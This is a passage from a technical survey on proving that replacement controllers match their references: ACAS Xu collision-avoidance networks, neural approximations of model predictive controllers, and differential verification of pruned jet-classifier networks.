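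A third collision came at the end of a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect it also caused many of the errors in their horizontal networks. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly as the angle passes 180 degrees.

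Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. This result has little practical value because the range is about 590 to 710 knots, and the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds only up to 600 knots. They found another real collision at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

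A slow ownship can be safe if the intruder is slow too. At the speeds Julian and Kochenderfer used, 200 and 185 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

### What random simulation misses

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by random simulation under the same ideal conditions, choosing speeds and angles uniformly from the full range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each vertical situation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

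A tester who ran one batch of the second kind would see no collisions about 93% of the time, and could then state with 95% confidence that the collision rate was below 2 in a million. The statement would be correct, since the measured rate was about 1 in 21 million, but the network would still steer some aircraft into collisions. Neither rate predicts how often collisions would happen in service, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

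The simulations were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. Among the vertically closing encounters, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A designer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes importance sampling, which can measure a rare collision rate with fewer simulation runs. The tester generates dangerous encounters more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. To do this, the tester has to know roughly which encounters are dangerous.

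### Faults in the table itself

Bak and Tran blame the compression in their paper's title, but they did not compare the networks with the original table in the encounters that ended in collisions. Their study therefore shows that the networks are unsafe, but not whether they are less safe than the table. The table is not perfect either. In the simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen described earlier, near-collision rates were almost the same with the table and the final networks.

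The collision at ±180 degrees is the most likely to come from the compression, because a network has to learn that the two ends of the range are the same angle, while a table can store the same scores for both. To tell whether the compression caused the other collisions, somebody would have to fly the table from the same starting points.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares two other systems in this way, the table-based ACAS X for airliners and the older, rule-based TCAS. The researchers searched 2,700 simulated encounters for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They found some, partly because ACAS X waits longer before alerting, though it was much safer overall. Waiting avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Running the same search with the ACAS Xu networks as the system under test and their table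 as the baseline would show which collisions the compression introduced.

The most thorough study of faults in a table also concerns the airliner version, which advises climbs and descents. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived a "safe region" for each advisory, the set of positions from which an intruder flying straight cannot come too close if the pilot follows the advisory. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and compared them with the table's advisory at all 648.6 billion grid points.

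With a three-second pilot delay, the table gave a potentially unsafe advisory at about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, even though a safer one was available. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they include points where no advisory could guarantee separation. At some of those points, giving no advisory may be the right choice. Katz and colleagues explain that the optimization penalizes alerts, so giving none scores best when a collision is unavoidable.

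In one of Jeannin and colleagues' examples, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward an intruder descending at the same rate. Had both continued, they would have passed each other's altitude while still well apart horizontally. Instead, the ownship leveled off in response to the table's advisory not to climb, and the intruder descended into it about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving the estimate.

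Some of the 15.2 billion cases are probably false alarms, because the analysis rejects any advisory the pilot could not safely follow indefinitely, while the real system often corrects its advice later. The 2.3% figure is for a development version of a different table, so it cannot be used as an estimate for ACAS Xu. The best evidence of possible faults in the ACAS Xu table is still Boniol and colleagues' finding that it violates four of the ten proposed safety properties.

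A check of grid points can also miss faults between them. According to Jeannin and colleagues, ACAS X blends the scores of neighboring grid points, and the advisory with the highest blended score may not be the best at any of them. For example, if three advisories score 10, 0 and 9 at one point and 0, 10 and 9 at the next, the third scores highest halfway between. Katz and colleagues also describe this blending, which strengthens the earlier doubt that matching a table at every grid point is enough.

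A rule about single advisories can also be too strict. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) adapted the safe regions to test an early set of VerticalCAS networks. They ran 42,032 searches for cases where a network gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one existed, and 3,957 of the searches found one. Many of these counterexamples lay near a point where the advisory has to change from "climb" to "descend", and an approximation is unlikely to switch at exactly that point. The researchers did not test the table, so the result does not show which faults the networks inherited from it.

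### Comparing two controllers over a whole run

A direct comparison would determine how far apart two aircraft could drift if they started in the same state but used different controllers. In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) calculate a limit on this distance for two networks that control the same machine. They require that whenever the networks' inputs differ by at most δ, their outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε, a condition they call (L, ε)-conformance. ε-equivalence is not enough because it compares the networks on identical inputs, and their inputs differ after the first step.

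To check this, they join the two networks into a larger one that takes a separate input for each and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs. An existing verifier can then prove that the output distance always stays below ε plus L times the input distance, or find a pair of inputs for which it does not.

The limit on drift follows from the machine's equation of motion. Suppose the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the controller's output, and A and B are fixed matrices. If d(k) is the distance between the two systems after k steps, then

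d(k) ≤ ‖A‖ · d(k − 1) + ‖B‖ · (L · d(k − 1) + ε)

where the bars measure the size of a matrix. Both systems start in the same state, so d(0) = 0. With h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L, repeating the step k times gives

d(k) ≤ ‖B‖ε · (hᵏ − 1) / (h − 1)

for any h other than 1. If h is below 1, the limit levels off. If h is above 1, it grows exponentially.

The purpose is to reuse an old safety proof. If a proof shows that the old system stays at least α from danger for k steps, and the limit on drift is below α, then the new system is also safe for those k steps. In practice, the limit is often too loose. One of Habeeb and colleagues' examples is a landing rocket that starts at a height of 60 and a speed of 40, with ‖A‖ = 1.001, ‖B‖ = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 2. The limit is 3.2 after 10 steps but about 30,000 after 100, which is too large to be useful. When they changed the example so that ‖A‖ was 0.801, the limit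 never rose above about 2. The actual drift was smaller than the limit in every test.

The method is hard to apply to a collision-avoidance system's advisories. Habeeb and colleagues checked eight pairs of vertical collision-avoidance networks in under a second each, but they compared the networks' scores, and the aircraft responds only to the winning advisory. A tiny change in position can switch the advisory from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, a difference of 6 degrees per second. Where this can happen, ε must be at least 6 even for identical networks, so the limit on drift cannot be tight.

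A later method, from *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), is also meant to avoid starting a proof from scratch when a new danger zone appears after a controller has been proved safe. It takes the mathematical certificate for a region already proved safe, shifts and stretches it to fit the area around the new zone, and adjusts it until the safety conditions hold again. Because the method starts with the existing controller, it addresses a change in the surroundings and does not measure how far a replacement would differ from the original.

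Two controllers can also be compared by sampling whole runs. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tests networks trained to imitate a controller that plans ahead. The researchers compared the distributions of the times each system took to settle. The test statistic, which measures the gap between two distributions, was 0.98 for a network with 30 neurons per layer and 0.31 for one with 45. Larger networks did not reduce it further. This comparison requires no access to the inside of either controller, but even if the distributions are similar, one system could settle quickly where the other is slow.

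## A model predictive controller replaced by a network

Unlike ACAS Xu, which uses stored advice calculated in advance, a model predictive controller works out what to do while it is running. At every time step, it takes the state of a machine, such as the current and voltage in a power supply, and uses a mathematical model to plan the next N inputs. It picks the plan that minimizes an objective function while respecting all limits on states and inputs, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the new state.

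For a linear machine and a quadratic cost, the controller solves

minimize Σ (xᵢᵀQxᵢ + uᵢᵀRuᵢ) + x_NᵀPx_N, subject to xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ

and to limits on every xᵢ and uᵢ. Here xᵢ is the state after i steps, measured from the target, uᵢ is the input, and the sum runs over the planned steps. Q and R set the penalties for being far from the target and for using large inputs. The last term estimates the cost after the plan ends. With a suitable last term and a suitable limit on where the plan may end, engineers can prove that the controller is stable, meaning here that it brings the machine to the target, and that it never breaks a limit.

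The drawback of model predictive control is computing time. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) studies a simulated chemical reactor whose controller had to act every 0.1 seconds, but planning took 0.71 seconds on average. A network trained to imitate the controller took 3 milliseconds.

For linear machines, engineers can also compute the solution in advance and store it, because the best input is a piecewise linear function of the state, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states and limits. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite a two-state system whose stored solution needed 518 kB and 12.9 milliseconds per evaluation, while a network needed 17 kB and 1.5 milliseconds. However, the original controller's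 stability proof does not automatically apply to the network.

### Inheriting stability from a margin

Let f(x) be the input that the controller sends to the machine in state x, and g(x) the input that the network sends. Replacing the controller with the network has the same effect on the machine as keeping the controller and adding a disturbance of g(x) − f(x) to its output. Engineers can design a controller to keep the machine stable under any such disturbance up to a chosen margin. If the network's worst-case error is within that margin, the machine is also stable under the network.

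This argument needs only ε-equivalence. Habeeb and colleagues needed a stronger condition because they compared two separate runs. This argument involves only one run, and at each step the network has to match what the controller would do in the machine's current state. The machine may take a different path than it would under the original controller, but it still reaches the target.

Schwan and colleagues prove a version of this for linear machines, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state. Their theorem has four conditions:

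1. The controller f tolerates any input disturbance up to m and, despite such disturbances, brings the state into a region E around the target.
2. A linear law, u = Kx, brings the undisturbed machine to the target. Under this law, a state in E stays in E even with disturbances up to m.
3. The network's error, measured as the largest difference in any single input, is at most m for every state in a flat-sided region X.
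4. The system uses the network outside E and switches to u = Kx inside it.

The machine then converges to the target from every starting state in X. In practice, X is the set of states from which the robust controller can find a plan, and the robust design ensures that the machine never leaves X.

The switch is necessary because the network's error may not disappear near the target. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + d, where x is the current state and d is a constant error of 0.05. The state then settles at 0.1 instead of the target, 0. The linear law has no approximation error, so it can bring the state the rest of the way.

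A larger margin makes the network's task easier but restricts the controller, which has to plan within tighter limits than the real ones to leave room for disturbances. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give the example of a drone that plans 30 steps ahead. By the end of the plan, the allowance for accumulated errors reduces the permitted range of altitudes by about 31% and of speeds by about 37%. Their design does not account for feedback correcting errors during the plan, and one that did could need a smaller allowance.

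### Calculating the worst-case error

Schwan and colleagues calculate the largest error over the whole region with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

They start with the network. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum s and returns a = max(0, s), a function called a ReLU. If s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the following constraints describe the neuron exactly:

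a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ s − l(1 − β), a ≤ hβ, with β equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force a to equal s when β is 1 and 0 when β is 0. Encoding the network therefore takes one binary variable per neuron.

The controller's output is the solution of an optimization problem, so Schwan and colleagues replace that problem with its optimality conditions. Each limit gets a multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the limit constrains the solution. At the optimum, the slope of the cost balances the multipliers, the solution satisfies every limit, no multiplier is negative, and a multiplier is positive only if the solution is right at its limit. The last condition is a choice between two cases, so it needs one more binary variable per limit. For the quadratic problems considered here, only the true optimum satisfies all the conditions, so the replacement is exact. The solver then maximizes the difference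 between the controller's output and the network's.

For example, take a controller that plans one step and picks the input u closest to the state x, but no greater than 1. It minimizes ½(u − x)² subject to u ≤ 1, for x between 0 and 2. A network with one neuron, a = max(0, 0.93 − x), imitates it with the output v = 0.93 − a. With s = 0.93 − x, which lies between −1.07 and 0.93, the constraints are

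- for the network: a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ s + 1.07(1 − β), a ≤ 0.93β
- for the controller: u = x − λ, 0 ≤ λ ≤ α, 0 ≤ 1 − u ≤ 1 − α

where α is the controller's binary variable. The two binary variables give four cases:

| β | α | States x | Controller's output | Network's output | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.93 | x | x | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 to 1 | x | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
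| 1 | 1 | none | – | – | – |

The worst-case error is exactly 0.07. If the controller tolerates errors up to 0.10, the network passes. A network that leveled off at 0.87 instead of 0.93 would have a worst-case error of 0.13 and fail. The rate of exact agreement would barely distinguish the two networks, since the first matches the controller on 46.5% of the range and the second on 43.5%.

The second network may still be stable despite an error of 0.13, since its errors might never push the machine in a harmful direction.

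### A power converter

Schwan and colleagues tested the method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. It has two states (current and voltage) and one input, the fraction of the time a switch is on. They designed a controller that plans 20 steps ahead and tolerates input errors up to 0.1, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each on 5,000 of the controller's decisions. The network's output differed from the controller's by at most 0.073, which is within the tolerance, so the network also keeps the converter stable wherever the controller can find a plan.

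In a real converter, the margin normally has to cover the distortion caused by switching. The network's error uses 0.073 of the 0.1 margin, which leaves 0.027 for the distortion. A designer who needs the full 0.1 for the distortion would have to build in a larger margin or train a more accurate network.

The researchers also trained a network to imitate an ordinary controller with no built-in margin. One of the network's layers solves a small optimization problem. Its worst-case error was 0.24, but the researchers proved it stable by another method. This method uses the controller's lowest achievable cost, J*(x), which measures how much work remains before the machine reaches the target. If the network's control input always reduces J* by at least a small multiple of the squared distance to the target, the machine must converge. The solver searched for a state in which J* fell by less than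 that and found none.

This direct method can approve networks that a margin would reject, but it guarantees stability only in some region around the target. Schwan and colleagues could not calculate that region exactly, and the part they could guarantee was very small. The network ran on an inexpensive 80 MHz chip, making 10,000 decisions a second and taking at most 27.5 microseconds for each.

### Solving times

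Each neuron and each limit adds one binary variable, which doubles the number of possible cases. A solver can discard most cases without examining them, but Schwan and colleagues still found that solving times grew exponentially with the size of the network. Longer plans also took more time because they contain more limits. Adding a state does not directly increase the number of cases, but each new state usually has its own limits.

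The constants l and h greatly affect how many cases the solver can rule out. To discard cases, the solver first lets β take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but inexact. In the one-neuron example, the true output at s = 0 is 0, but this relaxed problem allows anything up to about 0.5. If the designer had known only that s was between −10 and 10, the relaxed problem would allow anything up to 5, and the solver could rule out fewer cases.

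In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) compared eight ways to calculate these constants. The simplest passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. The most precise solves a separate mixed-integer program for each neuron to find its exact range. They tested both on a linear system with four states, two inputs and a nine-step plan, using 100 networks of each shape and a limit of one hour per problem. The average solving times cover only the problems that all the methods solved.

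| | 6 layers of 10 neurons, simple bounds | 6 layers of 10 neurons, exact bounds | 1 layer of 60 neurons, simple bounds | 1 layer of 60 neurons, exact bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case error** | | | | |
| Networks solved | 67 | 73 | 19 | 25 |
| Average solving time | 1,238 s | 885 s | 2,173 s | 1,820 s |
| **States reachable in four steps** | | | | |
| Networks solved | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
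| Average time to find bounds | 0.03 s | 1,126 s | 0.03 s | 431 s |
| Average solving time | 996 s | 5.7 s | 63 s | 7.8 s |

Better bounds helped only modestly with the worst-case error. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that the controller accounts for most of the difficulty, and tighter bounds on the neurons do not make that part easier. The variable counts support this, since the controller needs about 108 binary variables and either network needs 60. The controller's count comes from upper and lower limits on four states and two inputs at each of the nine planned steps. Even with exact bounds, three quarters of the single-layer networks were unsolved after an hour.

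The gains were much larger when the researchers calculated where the network could steer the system in four steps, a problem that does not include the original controller. Finding the exact bounds took longer than solving a single problem with simple bounds, but outlining the reachable region takes one problem per side, and the same bounds work for all of them. For the six-layer network and a region with ten sides, the whole calculation would take about 20 minutes with exact bounds and nearly three hours with simple ones.

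### A bound that depends on the state

Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, avoid binary variables altogether. They look for two numbers, γₓ and γ, such that

‖g(x) − f(x)‖² ≤ γₓ‖x‖² + γ

for every state in a box. Instead of describing each neuron exactly, they collect quadratic inequalities that its input and output must satisfy, and do the same for the controller's solution. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that solvers can handle without splitting it into cases, then finds small values of γₓ and γ for which these inequalities guarantee the bound. The method also works for smooth neurons, which the ReLU encoding cannot represent exactly. It allows limits on the controller's inputs but not on its states.

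In a two-state example, the researchers trained ten networks at each of five sizes, from 3 to 100 neurons. In every case γ was 0, so the permitted error is zero at the target. If γₓ were 0.04, the error could be at most 0.2 times the distance to the target. That bound would guarantee a margin of 0.10 at distances up to 0.5, but not farther out.

For small networks, the bounds were close to the largest errors found by sampling, but they became looser as the networks grew because every neuron adds another approximation. Drummond and colleagues left it to future work to prove closed-loop stability from these bounds.

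### Validating with sampled runs

Hertneck and colleagues use the same margin argument but check the error by sampling. Their reactor has two states and nonlinear dynamics, so the exact encoding of a quadratic problem does not apply. They designed a controller that tolerates input errors up to 0.0051, collected 1.6 million of its decisions, and used them to train a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons.

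Each validation run started from a random state, and the network controlled the reactor until it was close enough to the target for a simpler controller to take over. A run passed only if the network's error stayed within the margin at every state in the run. The runs are independent because their starting states were drawn independently, although the states within a run depend on one another.

If a fraction μ̂ of p runs pass and the true probability of passing is μ, Hoeffding's inequality states that

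P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2pt²)

Out of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives t = 0.0087, so with 99% confidence at least 99% of starting states lead to a safe and stable run.

This guarantee allows up to 1% of starting states to fail and does not identify them. It also holds only for starting states drawn the same way as in the test. About 45 runs exceeded the margin, although the reactor may have remained stable in those runs too. In return, the method works for nonlinear machines and any type of network.

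Schwan and colleagues object that sampling takes a lot of computation when the guarantee has to be strong, and note that this procedure took about 500 hours, though that figure covers the whole procedure, including collecting the training data. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when nearly every run passes. An exact binomial calculation on the same results would support a pass rate of about 99.8%. To show a pass rate of 99.99% with the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 265 million runs without a failure, while the zero-failure bound requires about 46,000. The reactor network could not have met that standard under either formula, because it exceeded the margin in 0.13% of runs.

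Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, follow a similar procedure. They fix the permitted error in advance, tighten the controller's limits to allow for it, and estimate the probability that the network's error stays within the permitted range throughout a run. If that probability is too low, they add training data and retrain the network.

### Guarantees for nonlinear machines

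Some recent work aims for a guarantee over all states of a nonlinear machine. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) proposes designing the training to meet a chosen error bound, so that no check is needed afterwards. Alsmeier and colleagues develop this idea by covering the operating region densely with training points. If the controller's output changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the network's by at most L₂, then a state at distance r from a training point has an error of at most

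e + (L₁ + L₂) · r

where e is the largest error at any training point.

The test used a simulated reactor with four states and a network with three layers of 32 neurons. The permitted error was 0.05, a tenth of the input's range. With e = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, every state had to be within 0.006 of a training point, which took 6.4 million points. The controller took an average of 20.7 milliseconds to calculate each output, so calculating all of them would take about 37 hours. The finished network was 35 times faster than the controller, and its largest error in 16,000 test decisions was 0.00086, far below the permitted 0.05.

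The guarantee is less firm than a proof by exact calculation because Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L₁ from the controller's behavior at 10,000 points, and the controller could change faster somewhere in between. Its output can also change abruptly where a different set of limits takes effect, so the nearby training point has to lie on the same side of any such change. They acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

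The method is also hard to scale up. Each additional state with the same range would multiply the number of training points by roughly 67, so a machine with six states would need tens of billions.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, studied two connected water tanks, again a system with two states. Their 200-neuron network returns a whole ten-step plan, and 38.56% of its plans respected all the limits. A correction procedure that repeatedly solves a simpler optimization problem raised this to 99.92%, and the corrected network was still about 105 times faster than the original controller.

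To establish stability, they bound the difference in the controller's cost function between the corrected plans and the best ones. The bound relies partly on sampling, and in each small region it holds for at least 95% of states with 99% confidence. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not by itself prove closed-loop stability, which requires the bound to hold everywhere. A machine passes through many states on its way to the target, and any of them could be among the exceptions. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole runs and counting a run as a failure if its error is ever too large.

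## A pruned network proved close to its predecessor

A neural network can also replace another neural network. If a trained network is too large or too slow for its hardware, an engineer might remove some of its neurons, a step called pruning. Pruning usually lowers accuracy, so the engineer trains the smaller network a little longer, which also changes the remaining weights. The original network is now the reference system. Because the two networks have matching parts, a verifier can compare them neuron by neuron, which it could not do with the table or the predictive controller.

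Teuber and colleagues studied such a replacement at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where detectors record particle collisions. The data arrive too fast for ordinary computers, so custom chips have to reduce them first. A network on such a chip could help by classifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, but it has to be very small to do so in time.

### Forty pruned networks

The researchers trained four networks, each of which takes 16 measurements of a jet and returns a score for each of five classes. Three of them had two hidden layers, with 20, 40 or 80 neurons per layer, and the fourth had four layers of 20. They removed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the neurons from each network, then retrained each pruned version for either a tenth of a pass through the training data or one full pass. This produced 40 pruned networks.

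The original networks classified about 75% of jets correctly. After retraining, 23 of the pruned networks were within about a percentage point of their originals' accuracy, while the other 17 had fallen to between 33% and 56%.

The researchers tried to prove that each pruned network picks the same class as its original for every input in a box. A box contains all inputs whose 16 measurements each lie within a set number of standard deviations of its average. They used five boxes, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations. If the measurements were independent and normally distributed, about 96% of jets would fall in the largest box but only 0.2% in the box of one standard deviation. A jet's real measurements are correlated, so the true shares will differ, but a proof for a small box may cover few of the jets the chip would have to classify.

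The networks had to agree only where the original's confidence was at least δ, which took eight values from 0.5 to 0.9999999. That made 1,600 cases in all. The researchers' tool, VeryDiff, proved agreement in 77 of them and found a disagreement in 1,427. It could not decide the other 96 within the ten-minute time limit.

The 17 damaged networks account for 680 of the cases. Even if all 680 contained a disagreement, at least 747 of the 920 cases for the other networks did too. Those networks were almost exactly as accurate as their originals but assigned some inputs to different classes. The counterexamples don't show how many real jets this would affect, and a box can contain combinations of measurements that no real jet has.

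### Why separate bounds fail

Calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting gives loose bounds, as the earlier example of two identical networks showed. Suppose the old network is a single neuron, f₁ = ReLU(x), and the new one is f₂ = ReLU(0.9x), where ReLU(s) = max(0, s) and x lies between −1 and 1. Then f₁ is between 0 and 1 and f₂ is between 0 and 0.9, so subtracting the ranges bounds f₁ − f₂ by [−0.9, 1]. The difference could reach −0.9 only if the old network received an x of 0 or less while the new one received 1, which can't happen because both receive the same x.

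Differential verification tracks the difference between the two networks as values pass through them. Before the ReLU, the two neurons hold x and 0.9x, which differ by 0.1x, or at most 0.1. A ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so the difference afterwards lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The true range is [0, 0.1]. If the permitted difference were 0.2, this bound would prove that the networks are equivalent, while the separate bounds would be inconclusive.

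The tool ReluDiff introduced this approach in 2020. It calculates a range for the difference at each neuron and uses it to calculate the ranges in the next layer. It loses precision at unstable neurons, whose inputs can be either positive or negative, so the ReLU may or may not set them to zero. At these neurons, ReluDiff keeps only the smallest and largest possible difference and discards how the difference depends on the input, which can make later ranges too wide. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, subtracting the range of x from the range of 3x gives −4 to 4, although 3x − x simplifies to 2x, which lies between −2 and 2.

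*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) bounds the difference at an unstable neuron with sloping planes, which still depend on the input, instead of two constants. At some neurons it also adds a new variable for the difference, so that an error made there can partly cancel in later layers. Adding a variable at every unstable neuron would take more time and could loosen the final bounds, so NeuroDiff uses rules of thumb to choose which neurons get one.

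The original network in the worked example takes two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The new network is a copy with every weight rounded to a whole number.

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, planes and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

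On 49 larger networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff, and its bounds were up to five times as accurate.

### Differential zonotopes

VeryDiff describes the possible values of each neuron with an expression of the form

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each e can take any value between −1 and 1. At the start there is one e for each input. A set of such expressions that share the same e's is called a zonotope. The range of each expression is easy to calculate, since it extends from c by the sum of the absolute values of the g's in both directions. Because the neurons share the e's, the zonotope also records how their values move together.

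The tool calculates three zonotopes side by side, one each for the old network, the new network and the difference between them. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. Each layer then changes it in two steps.

The first step is the weighted sum. If x and y are the values that enter the layer in the old and new networks, W₁ and W₂ are the weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the constants added to the sums, then

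(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term on the right is the difference carried over from earlier layers, and this layer adds the others. A zonotope can represent all of them exactly. If the weights have barely changed, W₁ − W₂ is small and the layer adds little. If pruning has removed a neuron, the difference at that neuron is its entire old output, so heavy pruning produces large differences.

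The second step is the ReLU. Each neuron can be positive, negative or unstable over the whole box, which gives nine combinations for a pair:

| Old neuron | New neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 |
| Positive | Positive | Unchanged |
| Positive | Negative | The old neuron's value |
| Negative | Positive | Minus the new neuron's value |
| Unstable | Negative | The old neuron's approximated output |
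| Negative | Unstable | Minus the new neuron's approximated output |
| Unstable | Positive | Approximated, with a new error term |
| Positive | Unstable | Approximated, with a new error term |
| Unstable | Unstable | Approximated, with a new error term |

Both neurons in the example above are unstable. VeryDiff replaces their difference, 0.1x, with 0.05x + 0.05e, where e is a new error term between −1 and 1. This gives the range [−0.1, 0.1]. Calculating a zonotope for each network and subtracting them would give [−0.5, 0.55]. That range is tighter than the one from subtracting plain ranges, because the two zonotopes share x, but each network's ReLU adds its own error and the two errors can't cancel.

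If the bounds are too loose for a proof, VeryDiff cuts the box in half along one input and analyzes the halves separately. Cutting the example at x = 0 makes the bounds exact, because both neurons are positive on the positive half, where the difference is 0.1x, and both outputs are 0 on the negative half. The tool chooses which input to cut by estimating how much each one affects the outputs, directly and through the error terms of unstable neurons.

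Cutting is practical for a jet's 16 inputs but much less so for an image's 784 pixels, because cutting every input once would produce 65,536 boxes for the jet and 2⁷⁸⁴ for the image. Teuber and colleagues also don't guarantee that cutting will eventually settle the question, so the tool is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, but not complete.

### How hard the problem is

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. The VeryDiff paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence.

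Proving that the two networks never disagree is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite problem, finding a disagreement, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution can be a list of which ReLUs output zero. Once that list is fixed, both networks become linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern produces a disagreement. The problem is NP-complete because a fast method for finding a disagreement would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

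Teuber and colleagues show that checking two networks for top-1 equivalence can encode the known hard problem of deciding whether some input to a network satisfies a list of strict inequalities. They build one network whose first output is always larger than its second. In the other, the first output is d and the second is −d, where d is the largest amount by which any inequality fails. If all the inequalities hold, d is negative and the second output is larger. The two networks therefore disagree on exactly the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities.

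Unless P = NP, no method can be fast on every pair of networks. But the proofs of this use networks built to be difficult, and a pruned network is usually much closer to its original than two arbitrary networks are to each other. VeryDiff settled 94% of the jet cases within its time limit. Tracking differences greatly speeds up proofs of ε-equivalence but not of top-1 equivalence, so the two are not equally hard to prove in practice.

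### Agreement where the old network is confident

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the verifier has proved that replacing the old network changes A's lead over B by at most 0.3. If the old network picks A, then A's lead is at least 0 in the old network and at least −0.3 in the new one, so the new network could pick B. A smaller bound, say 0.01, doesn't solve the problem, because the old network's lead can be smaller still. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, not just to zonotopes. In their tests on networks that recognize handwritten digits, tracking the difference reduced the number of top-1 proofs from 1,433 to 1,401 on one set and from 895 to 885 on another, because the extra calculations took time without giving useful information.

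Their solution is to require agreement only where the old network is confident. A classifier's confidence in class i usually comes from the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the z's are the scores and the sum runs over all classes. If pᵢ is at least δ, then (1 − δ) · exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the other classes, and so at least δ · exp(zⱼ) for each one of them. Taking logarithms gives

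zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9 the lead must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the lead changes by at most 0.3, the new network's lead is at least 1.9, so it must pick the same class. At δ = 0.99 the required lead is about 4.6, and at δ = 0.5 it is 0, which brings back the original problem.

To check this, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each pair of classes. It assumes that one class has the required lead in the old network's output and looks for the largest lead that the new network could give the other class. If the new network's lead for the other class is never above 0, the networks agree wherever the old one is confident enough.

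With more than two classes, this condition is stricter than necessary. In a network with five classes, the top class can score 2.2 above each of the others and still have a confidence of only 9/13, or 69%. The verifier therefore checks for agreement on some inputs that the definition excludes, and it may report a false counterexample. It did so at first in 62 of the jet cases. Further search found a real disagreement in 52 of them and left ten unresolved.

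The guarantee is more useful the more often the old network is confident. If the confidence scores of a 75% accurate jet classifier are well calibrated, they average 0.75. Since no confidence can be below 0.2 with five classes, at least a fifth of jets must then have a confidence below 0.9, and a guarantee at that level does not cover them. If δ is so high that the old network is never that confident anywhere in the box, the guarantee is empty because it holds automatically.

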